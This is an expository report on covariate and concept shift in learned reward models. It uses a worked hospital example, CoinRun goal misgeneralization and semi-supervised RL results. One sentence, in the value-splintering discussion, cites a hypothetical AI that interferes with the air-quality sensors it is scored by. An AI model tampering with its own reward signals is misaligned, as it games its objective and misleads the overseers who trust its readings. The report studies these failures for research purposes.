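# Covariate Shift and Concept Shift in Learned Reward Functions

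## Learned rewards and two ways that conditions can change

A reward model is a learned function that scores states, actions or outputs in place of a person. Developers build one when they want an AI system to meet a standard that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a document is useful, and when asking a person about every case would cost too much. They collect a limited number of human verdicts, fit a function to them, and use it to score the remaining cases. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries out behaviour and shifts towards whatever earns more reward, the reward model supplies the reward.

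The designer is the person or body whose values the reward model should capture, and the expert labels are samples of the designer's verdicts. The labelled conditions are the settings in which experts gave those verdicts, perhaps one hospital in one year. The unlabelled conditions are the settings in which the reward model runs without expert verdicts. Under covariate shift, the unlabelled conditions bring a different mix of inputs, but each input still deserves the same verdict. Under concept shift, the designer wants something different in the unlabelled conditions, so the same input deserves a different verdict. A reward model can still work under covariate shift, sometimes with repairs, but under concept shift it has learned to predict the wrong verdicts.

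### Fitting a reward to approvals or comparisons

The simplest labels are approvals. An expert looks at one output x and either approves it (y = 1) or rejects it (y = 0). Developers then fit a function p(x), the probability of approval, by minimising the binary cross-entropy, which is the average over all labels of

−[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))].

Suppose experts approve 90% of the outputs of one kind, and the model gives every output of that kind the same number p. The average loss is −[0.9 log p + 0.1 log(1 − p)]. It is lowest where 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. So the fitted reward is the approval rate in the labels, as long as the model is flexible enough to give each kind of output its own number.

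The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends this kind of classifier for tasks where the outcome determines how good an output is, and notes that it needs no pairs of outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the best-known case, the outcome reward model, which developers train on solutions to reasoning problems, with each solution labeled correct or incorrect.

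Most reward models for language models use comparisons instead. The expert sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, people often find this easier than putting a number on a single response, and do it more reliably. To turn the choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response a has a score r(a), and the probability that the expert prefers a to b is

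P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2.2 gives about 0.9. The formula is much older than machine learning. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929, who called the scores "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. For a language model, r is a neural network that takes the prompt and response together and returns one number. Developers choose its parameters to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. This is logistic regression on differences between scores.

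Because only differences enter the formula, adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A reward model trained on comparisons can therefore rank responses without determining how good any of them is, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating its raw score as an absolute utility. Otherwise, approval labels and comparisons carry closely related information. Suppose an expert independently approves a with probability p and b with probability q. When exactly one is approved, it is a with probability p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each score equal to the log-odds of approval, so an argument about approval rates will usually have a counterpart for comparisons.

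The Bradley–Terry model is also limited because it gives every item one score, which forces all preferences into a single order. If an expert's preferences run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of scores can reproduce them. Fang and colleagues note that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters to fit them. They add that the basic model's scores are static, although real comparisons vary with context, population and period. Statisticians have extended the model to handle this, for example with mixtures of several score functions or scores that change with time. A reward model with a single r lacks these extensions, so it applies the scores it learned in the labelled conditions everywhere.

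### Why labels cover only some conditions

Experts are expensive, so developers collect labels where experts happen to be available. The same thing happens throughout applied statistics. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) mentions social scientists who survey students at their own universities because students are easy to reach. Its clearest example is credit scoring, where a lender keeps the application forms (the inputs) of everyone who applied but learns who defaults (the outcomes) only among the applicants it accepted.

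This kind of selection can make a model useless in practice even when it performs very well on its own data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was harder to get than blood from patients, so the company used student donors as its healthy controls. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly using differences unrelated to the disease, such as age, hormone levels and diet.

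Reward models face the same imbalance, since a machine can produce millions of inputs but each verdict takes an expert's time. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is defined by this scarcity, as the system acts in many episodes but sees its reward in only a few. Reward models also cause some of the change in their inputs, because a system trained to score well starts to produce different outputs from those the experts judged. Dive into Deep Learning describes a similar case, in which a lender notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts lending on that basis. Soon all the applicants wear Oxfords, but they are no more creditworthy than before.

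### The two shifts, defined

Write x for the input to the reward model and y for the expert's verdict on it. The joint distribution P(x,y) describes how often each combination of input and verdict occurs, and it always splits into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x).

P(x) is how often each input turns up. P(y|x) is how likely each verdict is once the input is given. If the joint distribution differs between two settings, at least one of these factors must differ. With L for the labelled conditions and U for the unlabelled ones, the definitions are:

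- **Covariate shift:** P_L(x) ≠ P_U(x), while P_L(y|x) = P_U(y|x) for every input.
- **Concept shift:** P_L(y|x) ≠ P_U(y|x) for at least some inputs that occur in the unlabelled conditions.

For a reward model fitted to approvals, the true reward of an input x is P(y = 1|x), the probability that x is approved. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not this function, while concept shift changes the function itself.

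One can also factor the joint distribution as P(y)P(x|y). González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) explain in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that this suits problems in which the label causes the input. For example, diseases cause symptoms, so a diagnostic model may face a change in how common a disease is while each disease still causes the same symptoms. With expert approval, the input causes the label, because the doctor reads the document and then gives a verdict. P(x)P(y|x) is therefore the natural factorization for rewards, and the overall approval rate P(y) depends on both factors. It can change under either shift, or stay the same while both factors change.

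The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. An input outside the support of the labelled conditions has no labels near it, so the reward model must extrapolate to score it. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so P(y|x) has not changed, but the classifier has had no labelled cartoons to learn from. Labels can therefore be unhelpful even when a shift meets the formal definition of covariate shift. They are guaranteed to be useful only if every input that can occur in the unlabelled conditions could also have occurred in the labelled ones.

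### Where the terms come from

Statisticians call an input variable a "covariate". Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit the phrase "covariate shift" to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira was thinking of sample surveys and designed experiments, where the covariate follows one distribution among the observations and another in the whole population. To correct for this difference, Shimodaira gives each observation an importance weight, the ratio of its input's probability in the population to its probability in the sample.

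The idea of concept shift came from separate work on learning from streams of examples, where it was called "concept drift". In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) designed algorithms that keep a window of recent, trusted examples and store old descriptions in case an earlier situation returns. They cite Schlimmer and Granger's 1986 work for the term and attribute the drift to a "hidden context", something that affects the right answer but is missing from the input. In one of their examples, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. In another, a system learned to spot overloaded machines in a computer cluster using only the lengths of the processor and disk queues, but what counted as "overloaded" depended on the type of work the cluster was doing.

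Researchers have never agreed on how to use these terms. When Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions from the literature, they found one paper that used "covariate shift" for a change in P(y|x), which the term now excludes. They proposed "dataset shift" as the name for any change in the joint distribution and kept "concept shift" for cases in which P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. They classed cases in which both change as "other types", which they considered rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. González and colleagues also hold P(x) fixed in the concept shifts they study. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, instead apply "concept drift" to every change in the joint distribution. They call a change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift because it does not move the boundary between the classes.

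The narrow definition of concept shift suits rewards poorly, because a new setting seldom changes what people value without also changing which inputs occur. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) say that nearly all real shifts are unknown mixtures of different kinds of shift. They state this as background and did not set out to measure it, but it suggests that joint changes are not rare. This report therefore uses "concept shift" for any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes.

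### A running example: discharge summaries

A hospital uses an AI system to write discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. On the adult wards, doctors approve or reject each summary. For simplicity, assume that summaries differ only in whether they are brief or detailed. On these wards, 80% of summaries are brief and 20% are detailed. Doctors approve 90% of the brief ones and 50% of the detailed ones. The hospital fits a reward model to these decisions. The model's input is the summary without the ward, so with plenty of labels it learns a reward of 0.9 for brief summaries and 0.5 for detailed ones.

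The hospital then wants to use the reward model on the children's ward, where nobody has collected any labels. It knows that the mix of summaries there is reversed, with 20% brief and 80% detailed, but it doesn't know which ones the children's doctors would approve. In version 1 of the example, they judge summaries just as their colleagues on the adult wards do. In version 2, they need drug doses worked out by the child's weight, which brief summaries leave out, so they approve only 30% of brief summaries and 90% of detailed ones.

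| Setting | Brief: share | Detailed: share | Brief: approval | Detailed: approval | Mean approval | Shift from adult wards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult wards (labelled) | 80% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | none |
| Children's ward, version 1 | 20% | 80% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.58 | covariate shift only |
| Children's ward, version 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 | covariate and concept shift |

The mean approval rate is the average of the approval rates for the two kinds of summary, weighted by their shares. On the adult wards it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Version 1 gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, and version 2 gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78. Both kinds of summary occur on all the wards, so missing support does not cause the difficulty. In version 2, the ward is a hidden context in Widmer and Kubat's sense.

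On the children's ward, the reward model predicts a mean approval of 0.58 in both versions, because the summaries and the rewards it assigns them are the same. In version 1 this prediction is exactly right. The mean is lower than the adult figure of 0.82 only because a larger share of the summaries are detailed, and the model's preference for brief ones is still correct. In version 2 the model ranks the two kinds of summary in the wrong order. The true mean is 0.78, close to the adult figure, so an administrator who watched only the average might conclude that little had changed. If the hospital trained its AI to maximise this reward, the AI would come to write only brief summaries. Mean approval on the children's ward would then rise from 0.58 to 0.9 in version 1 and fall from 0.78 to 0.3 in version 2.

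The hospital has the adult labels, the reward model, and as many unlabelled summaries from the children's ward as it wants. The labels and summaries are the same in both versions. What can the hospital conclude about the children's ward from a reward model fitted on the adult wards?

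## Deciding which kind of shift is at issue

The hospital cannot tell from its data whether the adult doctors' verdicts apply on the children's ward, because versions 1 and 2 of the example produce the same labels and unlabelled summaries. It has to rely on what people know about the wards, the doctors and the reward model. Considering these in a fixed order makes it harder to confuse the two kinds of shift.

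### A procedure

1. Write down exactly what the reward model receives as input. A field that sits in the hospital's database but never reaches the model is not part of x. Neither is the last page of a summary, if the software cuts it off.
2. Name the person or body whose verdict counts, both where the labels come from and where the reward model will run.
3. Describe the labelled and unlabelled conditions: the place, the period, the patients, and the system that writes the outputs.
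4. Check which inputs from the unlabelled conditions could also have occurred in the labelled ones.
5. Take one of these shared inputs, hold it fixed to the last character, and ask whether it would receive the same verdict in both conditions. Repeat with inputs of other kinds, since one kind may keep its verdict while another changes.

Doctors disagree, so "the same verdict" in step 5 means the same probability of approval. If that probability is unchanged for every shared input, the hospital faces covariate shift, at least on the inputs it has labels for. A change for even one kind of input makes it concept shift. Inputs that fail step 4 are a separate problem, because nobody has judged anything like them under the old conditions.

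The restriction to shared inputs comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, who point out that P(y|x) can only be compared where both settings produce x. They make the comparison on a "shared distribution", which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both settings:

s(x) ∝ P_L(x) P_U(x) / [P_L(x) + P_U(x)].

For brief summaries this is 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16. Detailed summaries also get 0.16, so the shared distribution is half brief and half detailed. Measuring a difference in verdicts on this distribution requires labels from both settings. Without them, step 5 is a thought experiment, best done by a doctor who has worked on both wards.

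### Why the answer depends on the input

If version 2 is true and the input omits the ward, the same brief summary has a 0.9 chance of approval on the adult wards and a 0.3 chance on the children's ward, which is a concept shift.

Now suppose the hospital adds the ward to the input, so that each input is a pair, such as "brief, adult" or "brief, children's". One function covers all four pairs, and the verdict on each pair stays the same. Only the mix of pairs changes, since the adult wards produce none of the children's pairs. The same situation is now a covariate shift into a region with no labels.

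Reweighting the adult labels fails whether or not the input includes the ward. If the input omits the ward, the importance weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for brief summaries and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for detailed ones, but reweighting doesn't change the approval rate within each kind, which stays at 0.9 or 0.5. If the input includes the ward, every adult label gets a weight of zero, leaving no data to fit, because its input never occurs on the children's ward.

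The remedy does depend on whether the model's input includes the ward. Suppose the hospital collects as many labels on the children's ward as it has from the adult wards. If it pools them and still leaves the ward out of the input, the model learns a reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 for brief summaries and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 for detailed ones. It then scores detailed summaries slightly higher on every ward, which is wrong for the adult wards and far too weak a preference for the children's ward. Because the old and new labels contradict each other, the hospital has to keep them separate. If the input includes the ward, the labels don't conflict, so the hospital can keep the adult labels and add the new ones to cover the children's ward.

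Adding context also has a drawback. In version 1, the adult labels were exactly right for the children's ward. Once the input includes the ward, those labels support no conclusion about the children's ward unless we assume that the ward makes no difference.

Adding a variable helps if it already varies within the labelled data. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time there but only 61% of the time in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the input, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. When they put education back and retrained on West Virginia's records alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. This worked because education varies within West Virginia, so its records could show how education affects employment. The adult wards contain no children, so adding the ward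 to their labels gives the model no information about children. Adding the patient's weight might work better, since small adults also need adjusted doses, but the model would still have to extrapolate from small adults to infants. The census case was also easier because the experimenters knew which variable was missing.

Step 1 is harder for a neural network, which may discard information it receives. Cai and colleagues found this with DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a method that trains a network to represent old and new inputs alike. They used it to classify land use in satellite images, training on images from before 2013 and testing on images from 2016 onwards. DANN did no better on the newer images than ordinary training. It reduced the errors from a changed mix of features, but it also made the relationship between features and labels differ more between the two periods,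 which increased the errors from that source. A reward model trained with DANN on summaries from both wards might learn to discard the details that distinguish a child's summary from an adult's. It would then have a concept shift in its internal representation even if the raw text had none.

### Where concept shifts come from

The children's ward is a case of omitted context, or what Widmer and Kubat called a hidden context. Write u for the variable missing from the input. Then

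P(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) P(u|x),

so P(y|x) can change while P(y|x,u) stays the same, simply because different values of u now accompany the same x. On a mixed ward where a third of the brief summaries concerned children, doctors would approve 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 70% of the brief ones, although no doctor had changed any standard. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden variables of this kind lie behind many real shifts. Their examples include food stamps, where each US state has its own eligibility rules, so identical households can get different answers. They also show that a proxy, meaning an observed variable that carries information about the hidden one, can recover part of what is missing.

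Concept shift is more common when the input leaves out information the judge uses. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(x) dominate in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, while changes in P(y|x) are prevalent in tabular data, which often lacks important variables. A photograph of a cat contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, whereas a doctor judging whether a discharge summary is adequate also needs to know who will read it and what they already know. Many reward models are probably closer to the tabular case, even when their inputs are long texts.

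A concept shift can also come from a new judge, or from a judge whose preferences have changed. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) lists changes in culture, task requirements and expertise as reasons people's preferences change over time, and adds that new annotators may have preferences absent from the training data. If a new head of medicine asked for a full medication history in every summary, doctors on the same adult wards, with the same patients, would reject brief summaries they had approved a month earlier. The judge's identity could be treated as another piece of omitted context, but details about the patient could not replace it. The reward model needs some evidence of what this judge wants.

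Step 2 matters here. If the hospital's board is the designer and the children's doctors are just harsher graders, the labels would change between wards while the board's values stayed the same. The hospital would then need to correct for their harshness and leave the reward unchanged. If the children's doctors are the authority on what their patients need, the same change in labels is a real concept shift.

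In other cases, the usual signs of a concept stop occurring together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people before the twentieth century defined as the heart stopping. The definition worked because a stopped heart always came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Heart surgery broke this correlation, since a transplant patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for causing deaths. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and Franklin and colleagues expect that definition to change again if medicine learns to repair brains. They call it "model splintering" when conditions change so much that once-valid definitions and concepts no longer hold.

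How this example is classified also depends on what the input records. If it records only that the heart has stopped, the probability that the person is dead has fallen, and the shift is a concept shift. If it also records that a machine is circulating the blood and the brain is intact, the combination is new and no old verdicts cover it. People may still care about the same thing, whether the person is permanently gone.

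### CoinRun, where the reward never changed

A learned system can pursue the wrong goal in new conditions even when the designer's values haven't changed. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was always next to a wall at the far right of the level during training, but was placed at a random reachable location in the test levels.

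The trained agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward on every training level, so the training data fit both goals, and the agents learned the easier one.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how little the coin mattered. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. They attributed the difference of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one recorded level, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

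More varied training levels largely fix the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere. Both changes only added situations in which the two goals led to different rewards, without altering the value of the coin.

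This is covariate shift into a region without labels. One can tell it from concept shift by asking whether the right reward for the new conditions would have fitted the old labels. "Ten points for the coin" fits every training level perfectly, whereas in version 2 of the hospital example, a reward of 0.3 for brief summaries conflicts with adult labels that approve 90% of them. The difference affects which repairs can work. Armstrong and colleagues had an agent explore 50 test levels without any reward information. An algorithm then compared images from those levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training to produce two candidate rewards. After a human made a single choice between the two and the agent trained further on the chosen reward, it got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. This method can work only if the right reward is among the candidates, and under concept shift the old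 labels would have ruled it out.

CoinRun is indirect evidence about reward models, because what failed was a learned policy, which chooses actions. The game's own reward was correct throughout and would have been given for reaching a coin in any position. The agents also contained a "critic", a network that predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. The critic is closer to a reward model, since it learns to turn states into scores, and it failed too. It gave high values at the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. Its error also differed from the policy's. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A reward model trained on pictures of successful endings would face the same ambiguity, though these results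 do not show how often it would resolve it incorrectly.

Franklin and colleagues use "value splintering" for any case in which a value or reward function becomes invalid because correlations from the training data no longer hold. They apply it to CoinRun and to an AI that is supposed to reduce carbon dioxide, scores itself using a network of sensors, and starts interfering with the sensors. In the sensor case, a low reading no longer means clean air, so the same input should now get a different reward. In CoinRun, no input's reward changed. The term therefore indicates that a learned value has stopped working, but not whether the old labels are now wrong or were always incomplete, which matters when deciding whether to keep them.

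### When the new inputs have no old verdicts

Step 4 sets aside inputs that could not have occurred in the labelled conditions. One might try to include them by measuring concept shift as an average over everything the reward model will score. The usual measure is the average of |f_L(x) − f_U(x)| over the inputs in use, where f_L(x) and f_U(x) are the probabilities of approval in the labelled and unlabelled conditions. In version 2, with the ward left out, this concept-shift term is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44.

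Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that this average has no definite value once some of the new inputs lie outside the labelled support. By the definition of conditional probability, a function counts as P(y = 1|x) if averaging it over any set of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, gives the probability that an input falls in that set and is approved. Take a set Z of inputs that never occur in the labelled conditions. Setting the function to any number c between 0 and 1 on Z changes none of those averages, because Z has no weight in them, so the altered function is an equally valid version of P(y = 1|x). But Z does have weight in the new conditions, so an average taken there includes the term c × P_U(Z), which depends on the arbitrary choice of c.

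When the input includes the ward, Z contains every summary from the children's ward and P_U(Z) = 1. The "old" approval rate for the children's summaries could then be any number from 0 to 1, and more adult labels would not narrow this range.

Chen and Xia propose a measure that avoids the problem by comparing each new input with old inputs near it. They choose the pairs by optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving probability the shortest total distance. A small penalty on the pairing, called an entropy term, makes the solution unique. They average the difference between the old verdict on the old input and the new verdict on its partner. The result is always well defined because f_L is evaluated only where old inputs occur. An earlier version of the work, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), calls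 this a "pair" shift, as opposed to a "point" shift, which compares verdicts on the same input.

However, the pair measure mixes the two kinds of shift. In the hospital example without the ward, and with a negligible entropy term, optimal transport pairs brief summaries with brief ones for 20% of the probability and detailed with detailed for another 20%. The remaining 60% pairs brief summaries from the adult wards with detailed ones from the children's ward. In version 1, the matching pairs contribute nothing, but the mismatched pairs contribute 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.24. In version 2, the mismatched pairs contribute nothing, because the adult doctors approve 90% of brief summaries and the children's doctors approve 90% of detailed ones. The matching pairs contribute 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.20.

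| Average difference in approval rates | Version 1 (no verdict changed) | Version 2 (verdicts changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, weighted by the children's ward's mix | 0 | 0.44 |
| Same input, weighted by Cai and colleagues' shared distribution | 0 | 0.50 |
| Chen and Xia's pairs | 0.24 | 0.20 |

So the pair measure is larger in the version where no verdict changed. This does not make it wrong for its main purpose, which is to limit how large a model's error can be in the new conditions. Chen and Xia prove that

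new error ≤ old error + A × (covariate shift) + B × (pair shift),

where A and B depend on how steeply the model and the loss function can change. The bound holds in both versions of the example. The pairs would also be closer together with richer inputs than "brief" and "detailed", and if verdicts vary smoothly, close neighbours add little to the total. But where new inputs are far from any old ones, which is the case the measure was built for, a large value may mean only that one unchanged standard gives different verdicts on different things.

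The same caution applies to Chen and Xia's result on enzymes. They trained a model on 60 enzyme families to predict the temperature at which an enzyme changes state, and tested it on 120 others. Their estimated bound was generally just above the actual error, which supports it as a bound. But they also attribute the poor predictions to a large concept shift between families, which the pair measure alone cannot establish. The hospital could not calculate the pair measure yet anyway, because the estimator needs labels from both the old and new conditions.

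### Asking how the designer would have judged

Another way to give f_L a value outside the labelled support is to ask how the designer would have judged the input before. Chen and Xia's proof treats P(y|x) as a summary of how often things happen, but a judge also has dispositions towards cases that never came up. The hospital could try to test these dispositions by giving doctors on the adult wards summaries from the children's ward.

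This makes the question meaningful again, but the existing data don't contain the answer. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that labels from two settings are unpaired, meaning that each input has a verdict only from its own setting. Even a hospital with thousands of labels from both wards would have no verdict from an adult-ward doctor on a child's summary until it asked for one.

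The old judge's reply would also depend on what the judge is told. A doctor who treats adults might approve a brief summary without thinking about children's doses, but reject it if reminded that this patient's doses depend on weight. The first reply implies that the children's ward has a concept shift, while the second implies that the standard was the same all along and the ward only presented new cases. Similarly, a nineteenth-century physician shown a patient in the middle of a heart transplant might well give a different answer after an explanation of the operation.

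The informed reply is more useful for choosing a remedy. If the old judge agrees with the new verdict once they know the relevant facts, the reward model is missing those facts, and the hospital should look for a way to add them to its input. If the old judge still disagrees, the hospital has two standards and must decide which one to apply on the children's ward.

Sometimes the old judge has no answer for a new case. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents earned reward for reaching a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The researchers call this a mistake only if the agent was meant to collect lines. If the designer never considered whether to reward the red line or the yellow gem, there is no earlier verdict to recover, and someone has to decide now what the reward should be.

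## Using unlabelled experience when the reward stays the same

If the hospital concludes that doctors on the children's ward apply the same standard as their colleagues, its unlabelled summaries become more useful. They contain no verdicts, but they show which inputs the reward model will have to score, and an AI system can practise on them. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is the study of how to use such experience when a system can act in every environment but sees its reward in only some of them.

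### One reward for every environment

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) formally defined the problem and proposed an algorithm for it in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They credit the idea to Christiano and to Amodei and colleagues, who had discussed it earlier that year. They were motivated by robotics, where a reward may depend on the exact position of every nearby object. Researchers can measure these positions for a while in a laboratory, but they can't keep doing so wherever the robot works.

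Their definition describes each environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. There is a distribution p(M) over such environments. Developers draw two sets from it: L, where the system can see its reward, and U, where it can't. The goal is a policy π that does well across the whole distribution, meaning one that maximises

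E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H)],

where H is the last time step and the average runs over both the environments and the policy's behaviour in them. For a self-driving car, L might contain closed test courses and U might contain real highways and city streets.

This definition assumes that the function R is the same in every environment and that L and U come from the same distribution. A single R rules out concept shift, because the reward for a given state and action cannot depend on the environment.

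Version 2 of the hospital example breaks the first assumption if the state omits the ward. If the state includes the ward, the example breaks the second, because the hospital collected labels only on adult wards instead of choosing wards at random.

In their experiments, Finn and colleagues relaxed the assumption about the distribution. One robot, for example, always met a low obstacle in the labelled environment and a tall one in the unlabelled environment. The reward stayed the same throughout, so their results concern only covariate shift.

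### How S3G works

The algorithm is called semi-supervised skill generalization, or S3G. It has five steps:

1. Train a policy in the labelled environments, using the real reward.
2. Run this policy in the labelled environments and save its runs as demonstrations of good behaviour.
3. Run a new policy in the unlabelled environments and save those runs as well.
4. Adjust a learned reward function so that the demonstrations become more probable under it, compared with the other saved runs.
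5. Adjust the new policy to earn more of the learned reward in the unlabelled environments, then go back to step 3.

Steps 3 to 5 are a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. A human expert usually supplies the demonstrations, but here they come from the agent's own earlier runs. S3G uses the real reward only in step 1, and the later steps use the behaviour that this reward produced.

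Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. S3G trains its policies to maximise expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Without the entropy term, an ideal policy would always choose the best course of action, so its runs would show which one came top and nothing about the rest. With it, the ideal policy produces a trajectory τ (the states and actions of one run) with probability

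p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. A trajectory that earns 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. If only two trajectories are possible, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with total rewards as the scores, so the agent's runs carry the same kind of information as an expert's choices between pairs.

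Step 4 fits the learned reward R̃ by maximum likelihood. It maximises the average, over the demonstrations, of

R̃(τ) − log Z.

As with comparisons, only differences in reward matter, so the likelihood improves only if the demonstrations gain reward relative to other trajectories.

The difficulty is computing Z, since nobody can list every possible trajectory. S3G estimates it by importance sampling. It takes N saved trajectories and computes

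Z ≈ (1/N) Σ exp(R̃(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ),

where q(τᵢ) is the probability that the policy that produced τᵢ would produce it. Dividing by q stops common trajectories from counting too much. Suppose there are just three trajectories, with exp(R̃) equal to 6, 3 and 1, so that Z = 10. A policy that picks each with probability 1/3 gives ratios of 18, 9 and 3. These average 10, but a small sample could be far off. A policy that picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives a ratio of 10 every time, so a single sample is enough.

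Those are the probabilities exp(R̃)/Z that the ideal policy for R̃ would have, and step 5 moves the new policy towards them. Improving the policy therefore also improves the estimate of Z, which improves the next reward update. Early in training, when the new policy has produced few runs, S3G adds the demonstrations to the sample to make the estimate steadier. This procedure does not reweight the reward labels, which would be a separate use of importance weights.

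### Results on four simulated tasks

Finn and colleagues compared S3G with three alternatives. The labelled-only policy gets no training after step 1. Reward regression fits a network to the reward labels, then trains a policy on the network's predicted rewards in the unlabelled environments, much as the hospital would use its reward model. The oracle has access to the true reward in every environment.

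In the obstacle task, a point-shaped robot must get round an obstacle whose height it cannot observe. In the reacher task, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip within 5 cm of a target. The half-cheetah, a running robot, must clear a wall in a tenth of normal gravity. The researchers tested each method on a range of conditions, including the labelled and unlabelled ones.

| Task | Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelled-only policy | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
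|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | height 0.2 | height 0.5 | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-link reacher | arm mass up to 70 | arm mass up to 7,000 | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Half-cheetah | 0.2 m wall | 0.5 m wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

A fourth task gave the reacher a camera image instead of the target's coordinates and varied the target's position. The labelled-only policy succeeded 69% of the time, S3G 92% and the oracle 100%. S3G also beat reward regression on this task.

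Unlabelled experience helped in all four tasks, but the results for reward regression are more worrying for anyone relying on a reward model. Finn and colleagues expected a reward function to carry over better than a policy, because it doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions. That happened with the half-cheetah. But in the obstacle and reacher tasks, further training on the regressed reward left the policy worse than no further training, even though the true reward had not changed.

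One likely reason is that reward regression fixes the reward before the new policy starts to explore. If the network scores an unfamiliar state too highly, the policy learns to go there and nothing corrects the score. S3G adds those visits to the saved runs, and the next reward update lowers their score unless they resemble the demonstrations.

Finn and colleagues use "shaping" to explain how S3G could beat an oracle with the true reward. Shaping means giving an agent rewards that guide it towards the goal. The true reward defines success but may be hard to learn from with limited data. For example, if a reward measured only the distance to a goal, a robot pressed against an obstacle would score fairly well, and starting a detour would lower its score. S3G's reward changes as the policy improves, so it can act as a curriculum.

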